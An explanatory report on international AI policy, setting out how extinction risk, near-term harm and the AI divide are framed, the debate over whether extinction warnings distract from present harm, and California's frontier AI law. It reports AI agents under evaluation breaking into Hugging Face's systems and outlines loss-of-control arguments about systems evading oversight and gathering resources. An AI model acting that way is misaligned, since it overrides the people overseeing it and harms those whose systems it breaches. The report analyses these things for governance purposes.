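# Existential Risk, Near-Term Harm and the Search for Shared Terms in International AI Policy

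## Existential risk, near-term harm and missed benefit: the terms and the forums

International AI policy is the effort by governments to agree on how they will develop, test, share and restrict artificial intelligence (AI). No single treaty or agency governs it. The work happens in United Nations (UN) meetings, regional organisations, summits and standards committees, where participants often disagree about which problem they are trying to solve. Some want to prevent disasters that could kill millions of people, or everyone. Others want to stop harm that AI systems already cause. Many delegates from developing countries worry more that their countries will miss out on AI's benefits.

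### Four concerns

*Existential risk* is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. The usual argument is that this could happen through *loss of control*, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) summarises the steps of this argument. More capable systems will act without human supervision over longer periods and towards more distant goals. Training does not reliably produce the goal developers intended. Because resources help with almost any goal, a system that pursues the wrong goal will tend to gather them at people's expense.

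People who make this argument gained a real event to cite in the summer of 2026. AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body appointed by the UN General Assembly, concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that three conditions had occurred together in one real system: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it declined to treat uncertainty about one as a sign of safety.

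Seven months earlier, experts had judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Their assessment appeared in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs that report and co-chairs the UN Panel, so rival schools of thought hardly explain why the Panel's assessment is more alarming. The difference comes partly from the summer's events and partly from the definitions of loss of control. The safety report reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The Panel requires only that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop the system, so a breach that ends after a few days could meet its definition.

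*Catastrophic risk* is the risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths, that need not be permanent and that people can cause deliberately. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed biological misuse among seven kinds of abuse it had disrupted since December 2025. Fox Business, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, counted five case studies of researchers whose advanced biology work could also have served weapons development. Anthropic banned the accounts but did not know what the researchers intended. The New York Times reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that one scientist had asked for help with a grant application for experiments on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that many legitimate laboratories study. The researchers had also bypassed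 Anthropic's regional blocks and disguised their purpose, which is suspicious but does not prove that they were developing a weapon. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's interpretation because the company withheld the names, the countries and the biological agents.

*Near-term harm* is harm that AI systems already cause or are expected to cause soon. Its victims exist and can complain. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could give its chatbot, Grok, a photograph of a real person and get back an image of that person undressed. Privacy International, in *Collateral Damage*, lists women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors among the people in these images, which users made from ordinary photos posted online. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. Regulators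 responded by imposing duties on companies. Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, warned technology firms in September that they had only weeks left to put in place measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. A European Union (EU) ban on "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle doubts that Europe lacked rules and asks whether it will enforce the ones it already had.

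The last concern is about people AI does not reach. The *AI divide* is the gap between countries in access to AI and in the capacity to build, test and govern it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more than half the population uses AI in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, compared with less than a tenth in many lower-income economies. In a foreword to the report, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, linked safety to inclusion and asked for fair access to data and computing power.

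### What each framing settles

Vaishnaw's foreword fits neither of the two camps that newspaper accounts tend to describe, one worried about extinction and the other about present harm. Most developing countries have no company that trains *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so their ministries would have little to do under a rule limiting such models. Their pressing questions are about electricity, data centres, trained staff and the price of access. A minister in one of these countries may take warnings about dangerous models seriously and still put building capacity first.

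A *framing* is a way of describing a problem that determines which facts matter, who is responsible and what should be done. The three framings in international AI policy differ on nearly every point that negotiators must put in writing.

| | Extinction and catastrophe | Near-term harm | Missed benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time scale | The coming years and decades | Now | Now, with a gap that may widen |
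| Evidence | Laboratory tests, modelling, expert judgement, incidents read as warnings | Documented cases, audits, testimony | Adoption surveys, counts of computing power and skills |
| Who suffers | Everyone, including future generations | Identifiable people and groups | Countries and communities without access |
| Who is responsible | Frontier developers and the states that oversee them; attackers, in cases of misuse | Companies and public bodies that build and deploy AI | Holders of computing power, data and capital; governments that underinvest |
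| Usual remedy | Limits on models | Rights and liability | Investment |

The remedies can conflict. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, help address the AI divide because a university in a poor country can adapt one without paying a foreign company for every use. But they also make misuse harder to prevent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that such models help actors with few resources, but that nobody can recall them once they are released or be sure that their safeguards will stay in place.

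The existential-risk and near-term-harm framings differ most in their evidence. Deepfakes leave victims and files behind, whereas researchers studying risks from future capabilities have to rely on controlled experiments, models and theory. This creates what the safety report calls the *evidence dilemma*: policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time it is clear, it may be too late. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, think this concedes too much. They write that polls of experts on the odds of human-level AI collect personal judgements, not observed frequencies like those of a coin toss. They also object that multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by a practically endless number of future people gives a product that outweighs any present concern, including human rights. This is a fair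 objection to the multiplication but a weaker one to acting on judgement at all, because an event that has never happened has no frequency to observe, and governments insure against several such events. The evidence of present harm is also incomplete, as the safety report found many documented cases of scams and intimate deepfakes but little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

The framing also affects who is held responsible, even when the facts are the same. The UN Panel described the Hugging Face breach mainly as a problem of how companies train and contain AI agents, and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) attributed the same breach to a company's neglect of secure design and oversight. They argued that the system did what its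 builders had set it up to do, and that ordinary corporate liability "already suffices as grounds for action". They somewhat overstate their disagreement with the Panel, which had itself named neglected cybersecurity practice as the immediate lesson and discussed liability in its brief. Still, a government that follows the Panel will fund research on alignment and control first, while one that follows Tucker and colleagues will start with legal action.

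### The letters of 2023

These positions hardened over ten weeks in 2023. OpenAI had released its model GPT-4 that March. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, was dated 22 March. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It cited a race to build systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". Bengio and the entrepreneur Elon Musk signed, and the number of signatories eventually passed 31,000. The demand was narrower than its reputation suggests, since the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that research in general, and products already on the market, could continue.

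The letter's first footnote cites a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote that paper, replied on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that talk of "powerful digital minds" was hype that drew attention away from what companies were already doing. The harms they named were the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They blamed the letter's priorities on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made today. Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that Margaret Mitchell, one of the four authors and a former head of ethical AI research at Google, objected that nobody could tell what "more powerful than GPT4"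 meant. She added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

The two texts propose some of the same remedies. Both call for labels that distinguish synthetic media from real media, and for companies to be held accountable for harm. They disagreed about how to describe the danger, and above all about whether to speak of the machine as the agent. Gebru and colleagues wrote, "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," and Tucker and colleagues made much the same complaint three years later.

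On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, with more than 350 others by the count of Goudarzi (2023). No leader of Meta signed, as the center noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, argued that it was not too early to build institutions for AI, since the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19 arrived. The release also called it crucial to deal with harms that people were already suffering. The statement proposes no remedy, which is presumably why executives who had not paused anything in March could sign it.

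The two sides have continued to disagree about whether such warnings draw attention away from present harms. None of the three texts discusses which countries will have access to AI.

### Safety, ethics and security

Officials inherited the key terms of this dispute, which have no settled definitions. *AI safety* has a broad sense and a narrow one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define the broad sense this way: a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. By that definition, work to reduce bias in hiring software is safety research. They show that many people in the field would accept the definition if asked, but talk as though safety meant catastrophic risks from future systems, with bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal concerns. They prefer the broad sense for a practical reason, which is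 that how a field is defined helps determine whom governments treat as experts.

*AI ethics* usually refers to the work at that margin: fairness, accountability, transparency, privacy, and the treatment of workers and artists. *AI security* originally meant protecting AI systems from attackers, such as thieves who copy a model or hackers who feed it false instructions. Governments now also use it to mean protecting the public from people who use AI to do harm. The Grok pictures could come under any of the three terms, because they are a harm from an AI system, a violation of the rights of the people shown, and a case of malicious users getting past weak safeguards.

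Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, tried to determine what AI safety researchers study by counting papers. They searched two large databases in November 2023, added papers by following citations, and narrowed about 2,800 candidates to 383. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, where models fail on messy or unusual data. Extinction was a small part of the research. They warn that equating safety with existential risk shuts out researchers, misleads the public and breeds resistance to safety measures among people who doubt the extinction scenarios. Kasirzadeh had signed the extinction statement, so the warning does not come from a sceptic. The count is limited because the search terms included "robust", which brings in a lot of ordinary engineering, and because the review left out the online forums where much of the writing on existential risk appears. It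 does show that engineers use the word "safety" broadly, though ministers may still understand it more narrowly.

Confusion over the terms "safety" and "security" is understandable. The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition dropped all four to concentrate on emerging risks but kept the title. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. UN texts combine the two words in the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". Translation adds to the confusion, because Spanish *seguridad*, Russian *bezopasnost* and Chinese *anquan* can each mean either safety or security, and all three languages are official languages of the UN.

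The term *systemic risk* is also ambiguous. It means large-scale risk from the most capable models in the EU's AI law, but broad effects on society, such as job loss, in the International AI Safety Report. Two delegates can therefore agree that systemic risk deserves priority while having different risks in mind.

### What binds a state

The terms for the documents that meetings produce are also used loosely. A *treaty* is a written agreement that binds the states that consent to it. States normally consent by signing and then ratifying, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament. A state that stays out, or signs but never ratifies, has no duty to carry the treaty out.

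A *framework convention* is a binding treaty that sets general duties and leaves the detail to national law or later agreements. The familiar model is the 1992 UN climate convention, whose parties accepted broad obligations. Binding emission targets for rich countries came five years later in the Kyoto Protocol, a separate treaty that the United States signed but never ratified.

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the UN General Assembly. The Assembly's resolutions are only recommendations on almost every subject, but it can make decisions about the UN's own affairs, such as approving the budget and creating new bodies. Resolution 79/325 of August 2025 established the scientific Panel and a yearly conference, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It placed no duty concerning AI on any state or company. The Security Council can bind every member, but any of its five permanent members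 can veto a decision.

*Soft law* is the name for principles, declarations and codes that states endorse without being legally bound. Even well-informed people mistake it for law. In a footnote to the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute cited the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, as "legal precedent" and wrote that they "require" AI systems to function without unreasonable risk. The principles are not legally binding. Soft law can become binding when a legislature copies its wording into a statute or a buyer writes it into a contract, but this process is slow and uneven, and soft law suits some purposes badly. A *red line*, meaning a use or behaviour of AI that states agree must never be permitted, is of little use if a state may cross it without breaking an obligation.

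### Who meets in Geneva

Geneva houses the UN's European headquarters and several dozen international organisations, some of which now deal with AI. Their powers vary widely.

| Body | Its business with AI | What it may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | AI policy in general; open to all states, with companies, researchers and civil society | No binding rules; it exists for discussion and the exchange of practice |
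| Human Rights Council | Effects on human rights | Resolutions without legal force; it can also appoint investigators and commission reports |
| International Telecommunication Union | Technical standards; the yearly AI for Good summit | Voluntary standards; its binding rules concern telecommunications and radio |
| International Organization for Standardization and International Electrotechnical Commission | Technical standards, including for how companies manage AI | Voluntary standards, which a law or contract can make compulsory |
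| Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons | Weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention | Recommendations by consensus; parties to a 1980 weapons convention may turn them into a binding protocol |
| International Labour Organization | Automated management, working conditions | Conventions that bind the states that ratify them |

The World Trade Organization, the World Health Organization and the World Intellectual Property Organization are also based in the city, and each deals with AI within its own field.

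The newest forum is the Global Dialogue, for which the United Nations scheduled a first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and a second in New York in May 2027. The themes proposed beforehand bring together wording from the past three years, including social and economic implications, AI divides, "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, and human rights. Another theme is *interoperability*, which in governance means that countries can compare and rely on one another's rules, tests and reports. The themes do not mention extinction or loss of control by name. The nearest phrase, "robust human oversight", appears under human rights.

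Military AI is handled in other forums. The scientific Panel, which supplies the Dialogue with evidence, may report only on non-military uses, and the experts on autonomous weapons work under a separate convention with its own membership. The Geneva bodies that can produce binding rules cover narrow subjects such as weapons, labour or radio, while the Dialogue has a broad remit over AI but can only discuss it. A government that wanted a binding limit on civilian frontier models would have to persuade other states to open a new negotiation, because no body in Geneva has a mandate to adopt one.

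## Whether warnings of extinction distract from near-term harm

Gebru and her co-authors responded to the 2023 pause letter by saying that it drew attention away from what companies were already doing. Other critics took up the point, and it became one of the most common objections to talk of human extinction. In June 2023, an editorial in *Nature* dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" as unconstructive. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it. The objection matters to governments because it implies that every hour officials spend on loss of control is an hour not spent helping people like those in the Grok pictures.

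### The argument and its mirror image

As premises and a conclusion, the distraction argument looks like this:

1. Public attention, officials' time and research money are limited.
2. Warnings of extinction take a share that would otherwise go to harms AI already causes.
3. Governments fail to regulate harms that receive too little attention and money.
4. Therefore, warnings of extinction leave near-term harms unregulated.

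Many versions of the distraction argument also include a claim about who benefits. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from newspapers, blogs and interviews. They listed four effects that critics attribute to talk of existential risk: it inflates hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write bills about systems nobody has built yet.

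Swoboda and colleagues found little support for these claims. They doubt, for instance, that extinction talk caused the investment boom, because the release of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper comes partly from one side of the dispute. It nevertheless states the critics' case more carefully than most critics do. Nick Clegg's remarks as Meta's president of global affairs also complicate the charge that extinction talk serves technology companies. Like the critics, he said that current problems deserved full attention, and he was sceptical of speculative predictions.

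People who fear catastrophe have the opposite complaint, that work on bias and deepfakes leaves no room to prepare for something far worse. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that ethics concerns are "poisoning the well" for existential ones. It says the word "safety" became so unwelcome to the US administration and many in Congress that people warning of extinction struggled to get a hearing. A commenter recalled that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of extinction by AI, had complained of small modern issues that "derailed" the effort to stop AI killing everyone. Another reasoned that someone who thinks the real problem is racist software or lost jobs will look for a fix to that problem, may draw money and talent away from alignment research, and will be content for AI development to continue once that problem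 is solved.

Both complaints assume that the total amount of concern about AI is fixed, so more concern for one cause means less for the other. Parliamentary time is limited in this way, but public concern may not be, because a scandal over deepfakes could make people more willing to believe that AI is dangerous in other ways.

### What headlines did to readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used three online experiments with 10,800 people to test whether warnings of extinction distract from near-term harm. They asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times, so that the items would differ in content but not in tone. One group read five items about existential risk, a second read five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about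 AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. All participants came from the survey platform Prolific, in samples balanced for ideology and gender.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the February 2024 experiment, they rated AI's *capability* to cause each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately about *likelihood* within ten years and *impact* if the outcome occurred. The June experiment used all three measures. The table gives the average change in ratings among people who had read the existential-risk headlines.

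| Rating | February 2024: 3,000 in the US | May 2024: 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | June 2024: 4,800 in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

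*Not statistically significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple tests.

The headlines made existential harm seem more feasible, but they did not consistently make immediate harm seem less serious. The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the May experiment, which fits the distraction argument but narrowly missed significance after correction (adjusted p = 0.051). The larger June experiment did not reproduce it. In every group in June, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so, but they rated the impact of the two about equally.

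The LessWrong post calls the result "rather definitive" and reads it as showing that existential warnings raise concern about present harms. That overstates the result, since the increase found in February was smaller in June and no longer statistically significant. The experiment also doesn't settle the reverse complaint, that attention to present harms distracts from extinction risk. Hoes and Gilardi showed one group only headlines about immediate risks, but the regressions they report concern the existential headlines. Another reader of the post likewise noted that even if fear of extinction does not crowd out concern about bias, concern about bias might still reduce fear of extinction.

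A larger difficulty is that participants can rate every risk nine out of ten, while a finance ministry has to divide a limited budget among programmes. The experiments therefore show that people can worry about one risk without worrying less about another, but not whether the risks compete for staff or money. They also measured reactions to five headlines, whereas the distraction argument is about years of coverage and lobbying. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, makes a similar distinction. It counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich announcement than in the title of the paper on the experiments, saying that discussion of long-term risks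 does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

### Newspapers, legislators and money

Distraction might still happen in the press. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish debate, opens by observing that much media attention had gone to long-term risks and fears of extinction. Article counts suggest otherwise. In a worldwide sample of news articles, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that societal risks received the most coverage, while existential risks ranked behind legal, content-safety and cognitive ones. In the American press, according to *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), about a fifth of the articles in both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets reported on misinformation. Failures of AI systems themselves, the category closest to loss of control, received little coverage. These counts don't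 measure prominence, and a warning signed by famous scientists may attract more attention than a dozen reports on biased software.

The same American study found low coverage of human-computer interaction, the category that includes overreliance on AI. This fits a subtler version of the distraction argument in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026). A catastrophe is a specific event that people can picture, whereas harm from daily use builds up through repetition, perhaps without any single chatbot conversation breaking a rule. On this view, slow harms get less attention because they are undramatic, and they would probably lose attention to deepfake scandals as well as to extinction. The paper argues from research on social media and does not measure attention to AI directly.

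Most of the evidence on legislators is American, and most of it counts against the distraction argument. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared reports by state AI committees with research on human-computer interaction. Misinformation appeared in 44% of the committee reports and overreliance on AI in 27%. None discussed AI that pursues its own goals or conflicts with human ones, which 48% of the research papers discussed. If either concern has displaced the other in these committees, present harms have displaced loss of control. Swoboda and colleagues add that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They concede that the Bletchley summit emphasised existential risk, but think it natural for an international meeting to concentrate on global dangers, much as climate summits put warming ahead of local air pollution.

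Even a broad count of AI-specific documents would make near-term harms look less regulated than they are. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) draws on a project that scored more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents for how fully they cover each of 24 kinds of AI risk. The archive behind that project usually leaves out general laws that also apply to AI, and discrimination, fraud and privacy fall largely under such laws.

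Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who once made the distraction argument, has withdrawn it. The LessWrong post quotes him distinguishing two versions, one about individual opinion and one about the coalitions that lobby on policy, and saying he no longer believes either. He cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which benefited both safety and ethics campaigners although they were generally unwilling to work together. Extinction warnings may also attract less attention than their critics suppose. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) write in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced sustained public mobilisation. They work for advocacy and campaign organisations that want the public engaged, so they have little reason to play down a message that works.

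Many specialists worry about both catastrophe and present harm, so they do not divide neatly into two camps. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 risks worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by only 26.8%. Concentration of power, disinformation, the loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities followed, each chosen by between 21% and 24%.

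The distraction argument remains most plausible, and least tested, when applied to funding. Swoboda and colleagues note that AI ethics organisations have continued to receive funding, but this does not show how much more they might have received without the warnings. They also accept that some trade-offs exist. A regulator worried about bias might require companies to clean their training data, while one worried about loss of control might consider that effort useless. Showing that extinction warnings left the victims of present harm worse off would require budget and staffing figures from before and after 2023, and a way to separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of ChatGPT.

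### Two literatures that rarely meet

Governments also depend on researchers for advice, and if the people who study catastrophe and the people who study injustice never work together, each group will give ministers incomplete advice. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate the two groups are by examining who co-authors papers with whom. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for safety and ethics keywords, then used a language model to check each match. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 used only safety keywords, 2,959 used only ethics keywords and 609 used both.

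Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations joined people in the same category. Chains of co-authorship connected only 16.9% of safety-ethics author pairs within five steps, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. They call this a schism and say the links across it depend on a handful of go-betweens, since the best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest routes between the groups. But the figure was 86.4% in the shuffled network, so most of that dependence comes from a general pattern in co-authorship, where a few prolific people connect many of the others. The word "schism" also fits poorly with the finding that 51% of the authors in the network had used keywords from both fields, although a single keyword from the second field was enough to put someone in that group.

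The even split between safety and ethics papers is also some evidence against the claim that warnings of extinction distract from near-term harm. If those warnings had drawn much research away from present harms, we would expect the ethics literature to be much smaller than the safety literature. The comparison is rough because "safety" papers at these conferences include a good deal of ordinary engineering.

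In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) analyzed the content of 1,775 ethics papers from the field's two main conferences and 1,780 safety papers, which they gathered by extending the collection from their earlier review. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field and on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. They used the scores to sort the 3,536 papers with available texts into four kinds.

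| Kind of paper | What it does | Share or number |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Does not engage with the other field in substance | 95.4% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Sets the two fields' concerns side by side without confronting their disagreements | 72 papers |
| Critical bridging | Works through the disagreement and builds something jointly | 59 papers |
| Radical confrontation | Rejects the other field's way of seeing the problem | 32 papers |

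Open hostility is therefore rare in published papers, though this may not hold on social media. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, for instance by arguing that fear of future threats hides the damage present systems do. The huge share of disengaged papers is less alarming than it looks, because a paper on noisy images, for example, has no particular reason to discuss racial justice. The scoring also warrants some caution. When the researchers graded a sample themselves, their agreement with the model was modest (0.48 and 0.38, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's explanations and revised their own grades where they were persuaded, so the higher figures do not come from independent judgements.

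The two fields nevertheless work on several of the same problems. Researchers in both want to know why a model reached its answer, though ethics researchers usually ask on behalf of a person refused a loan or a job, and safety researchers ask in order to monitor and control the system. Both groups distrust the benchmarks companies use to show that models are safe. Both also study malicious use, missing information about training data, weak governance, and how to give AI systems human values, though one group tends to ask whose values and the other how to instil them. Only ethics papers dealt with racial disparity and the lack of any way to appeal an automated decision, while self-improving systems and collusion between AI agents appeared mostly in safety papers. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with making models resistant to attack, which a fifth of the disengaged papers covered.

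### Proposals that refuse the choice

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose that the fields start from shared problems and set aside their philosophical differences. One such problem is that safeguards can conflict. Methods that stop a language model producing toxic speech have also biased it against marginalised groups, so a team that tests only for toxicity may report an improvement where a fairness team would find new harm. Another is agreeing on what a safety test can prove. A regulator could use such work without deciding whether extinction is likely. The best objection, which they raise themselves, is that seeking common ground may weaken governance when two remedies are incompatible and it ought to choose between them. Their study also excludes funding, which they acknowledge may be a main cause of the hostility, and working on shared problems will not resolve a dispute over grants.

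Their earlier review recommended a broader, pluralistic idea of safety that accommodates every motive. A reader of the LessWrong post raises the hardest objection from the other side. The reader thinks alignment is probably not "an elephant you can eat one bite at a time". Each repaired fault makes a system easier to sell and its successor easier to justify, but does not make a far more capable system controllable. This objection is strong against anyone who treats debiasing as a substitute for research on control, but much weaker against a government that pays for both.

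Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct another argument, which holds that AI can threaten humanity only if people are careless, greedy or malicious. Since there are good reasons to restrain such people anyway, the argument goes, there is little need for special work on superintelligence. They answer that nobody can tell which failings matter most without studying the scenarios the argument would set aside. And if every accident counts as a human failing, the argument becomes true by definition and gives regulators nothing to act on.

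Kasirzadeh (2024) makes the most ambitious proposal, arguing in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that the two kinds of harm are not separate. She calls the familiar picture *decisive* risk, in which catastrophe comes as one abrupt event, usually caused by a superintelligent system. *Accumulative* risk leads to the same outcome through smaller disruptions that build up over time and weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". She compares this to climate change, where emissions that each seem minor add up to a major effect.

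The mechanism has four steps. Many ordinary AI systems cause local damage, each in its own part of the economy or politics. The damage spreads to connected parts. Separate problems then make one another worse, as when surveillance erodes trust in government and distrust makes disinformation more effective. With each round society becomes less able to correct itself, until it collapses under a shock it would once have absorbed. In a scenario Kasirzadeh sets in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible. A cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, governments that no longer trust one another cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

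If she is right, officials who fight disinformation or protect privacy are already working on existential risk, and the distraction argument no longer applies. She wants governments to address decisive risk through central control of advanced AI, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation, and accumulative risk through many sector-by-sector monitors that share data, as financial regulators do.

Kasirzadeh acknowledges that societies have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future, but argues that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier civilisation, and cites COVID-19. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but most economies recovered from it, so it does not show that the damage would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also treats permanence as essential, and describes widespread damage to institutions as only "the beginning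 of the argument". Swoboda and colleagues use "existential risk" primarily for extinction, so they would need another term for most of Kasirzadeh's scenario. *Catastrophic risk* fits it better until someone shows why recovery would fail, and Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker version of her hypothesis under that name.

Jedlička makes the most damaging criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that Kasirzadeh counts only feedback that makes things worse and leaves out the strikes, elections, boycotts and other conflicts through which societies change course. He says the same of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), which describes people slowly losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over their roles. The criticism is largely fair, although Kasirzadeh does allow for temporary recoveries. In one of her examples, citizens resist surveillance,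 but their resistance only brings more of it. Jedlička's alternative is not especially comforting, since he expects that anticipation of advanced AI could set off major social conflict before the technology arrives.

His objection weakens the forecast more than it weakens the case for monitoring, because people can resist only the harms they know about. The monitors would still need to know when a series of ordinary harms has become something worse. Kasirzadeh says they would need clear thresholds, but leaves others to set them.

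## What counts as risk in the laws of California, Colorado and the European Union

A law that requires companies to prevent catastrophe or discrimination must define which events count, and the definition usually follows from how the law's sponsors first framed the risk. California's frontier AI law defines risk by the number of deaths and the dollar value of damage. Colorado's law covers decisions about individual people, such as who gets a job or a loan. The EU's AI Act covers both kinds of danger but uses a separate scale for each.

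### California counts casualties

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed what the law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), describes as a stricter version. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its definition of *catastrophic risk*, which appears in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has three conditions, and all of them must hold:

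1. There is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to serious harm.
2. The harm would be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident.
3. In that incident the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

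The definition does not mention extinction, and it includes loss of control only as one possible cause of a countable number of casualties. A legislator who feared the end of humanity and one who feared a single chemical attack could therefore both vote for it.

The definition covers only harm from a single incident. It therefore excludes Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, in which small harms build up over years, and would also exclude $2 billion of losses from thousands of separate frauds. A $2 billion cyberattack would probably fall outside it too if a criminal personally directed the model, since the cyberattack condition applies only where meaningful human oversight is missing. Legislators also excluded risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form.

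California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, such as additions and multiplications. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their assessments. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. But the law does not set a level of risk that would bar a company from releasing a model. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and must keep to them, so a company with a vague framework has fewer ways to break the law than one with a precise framework.

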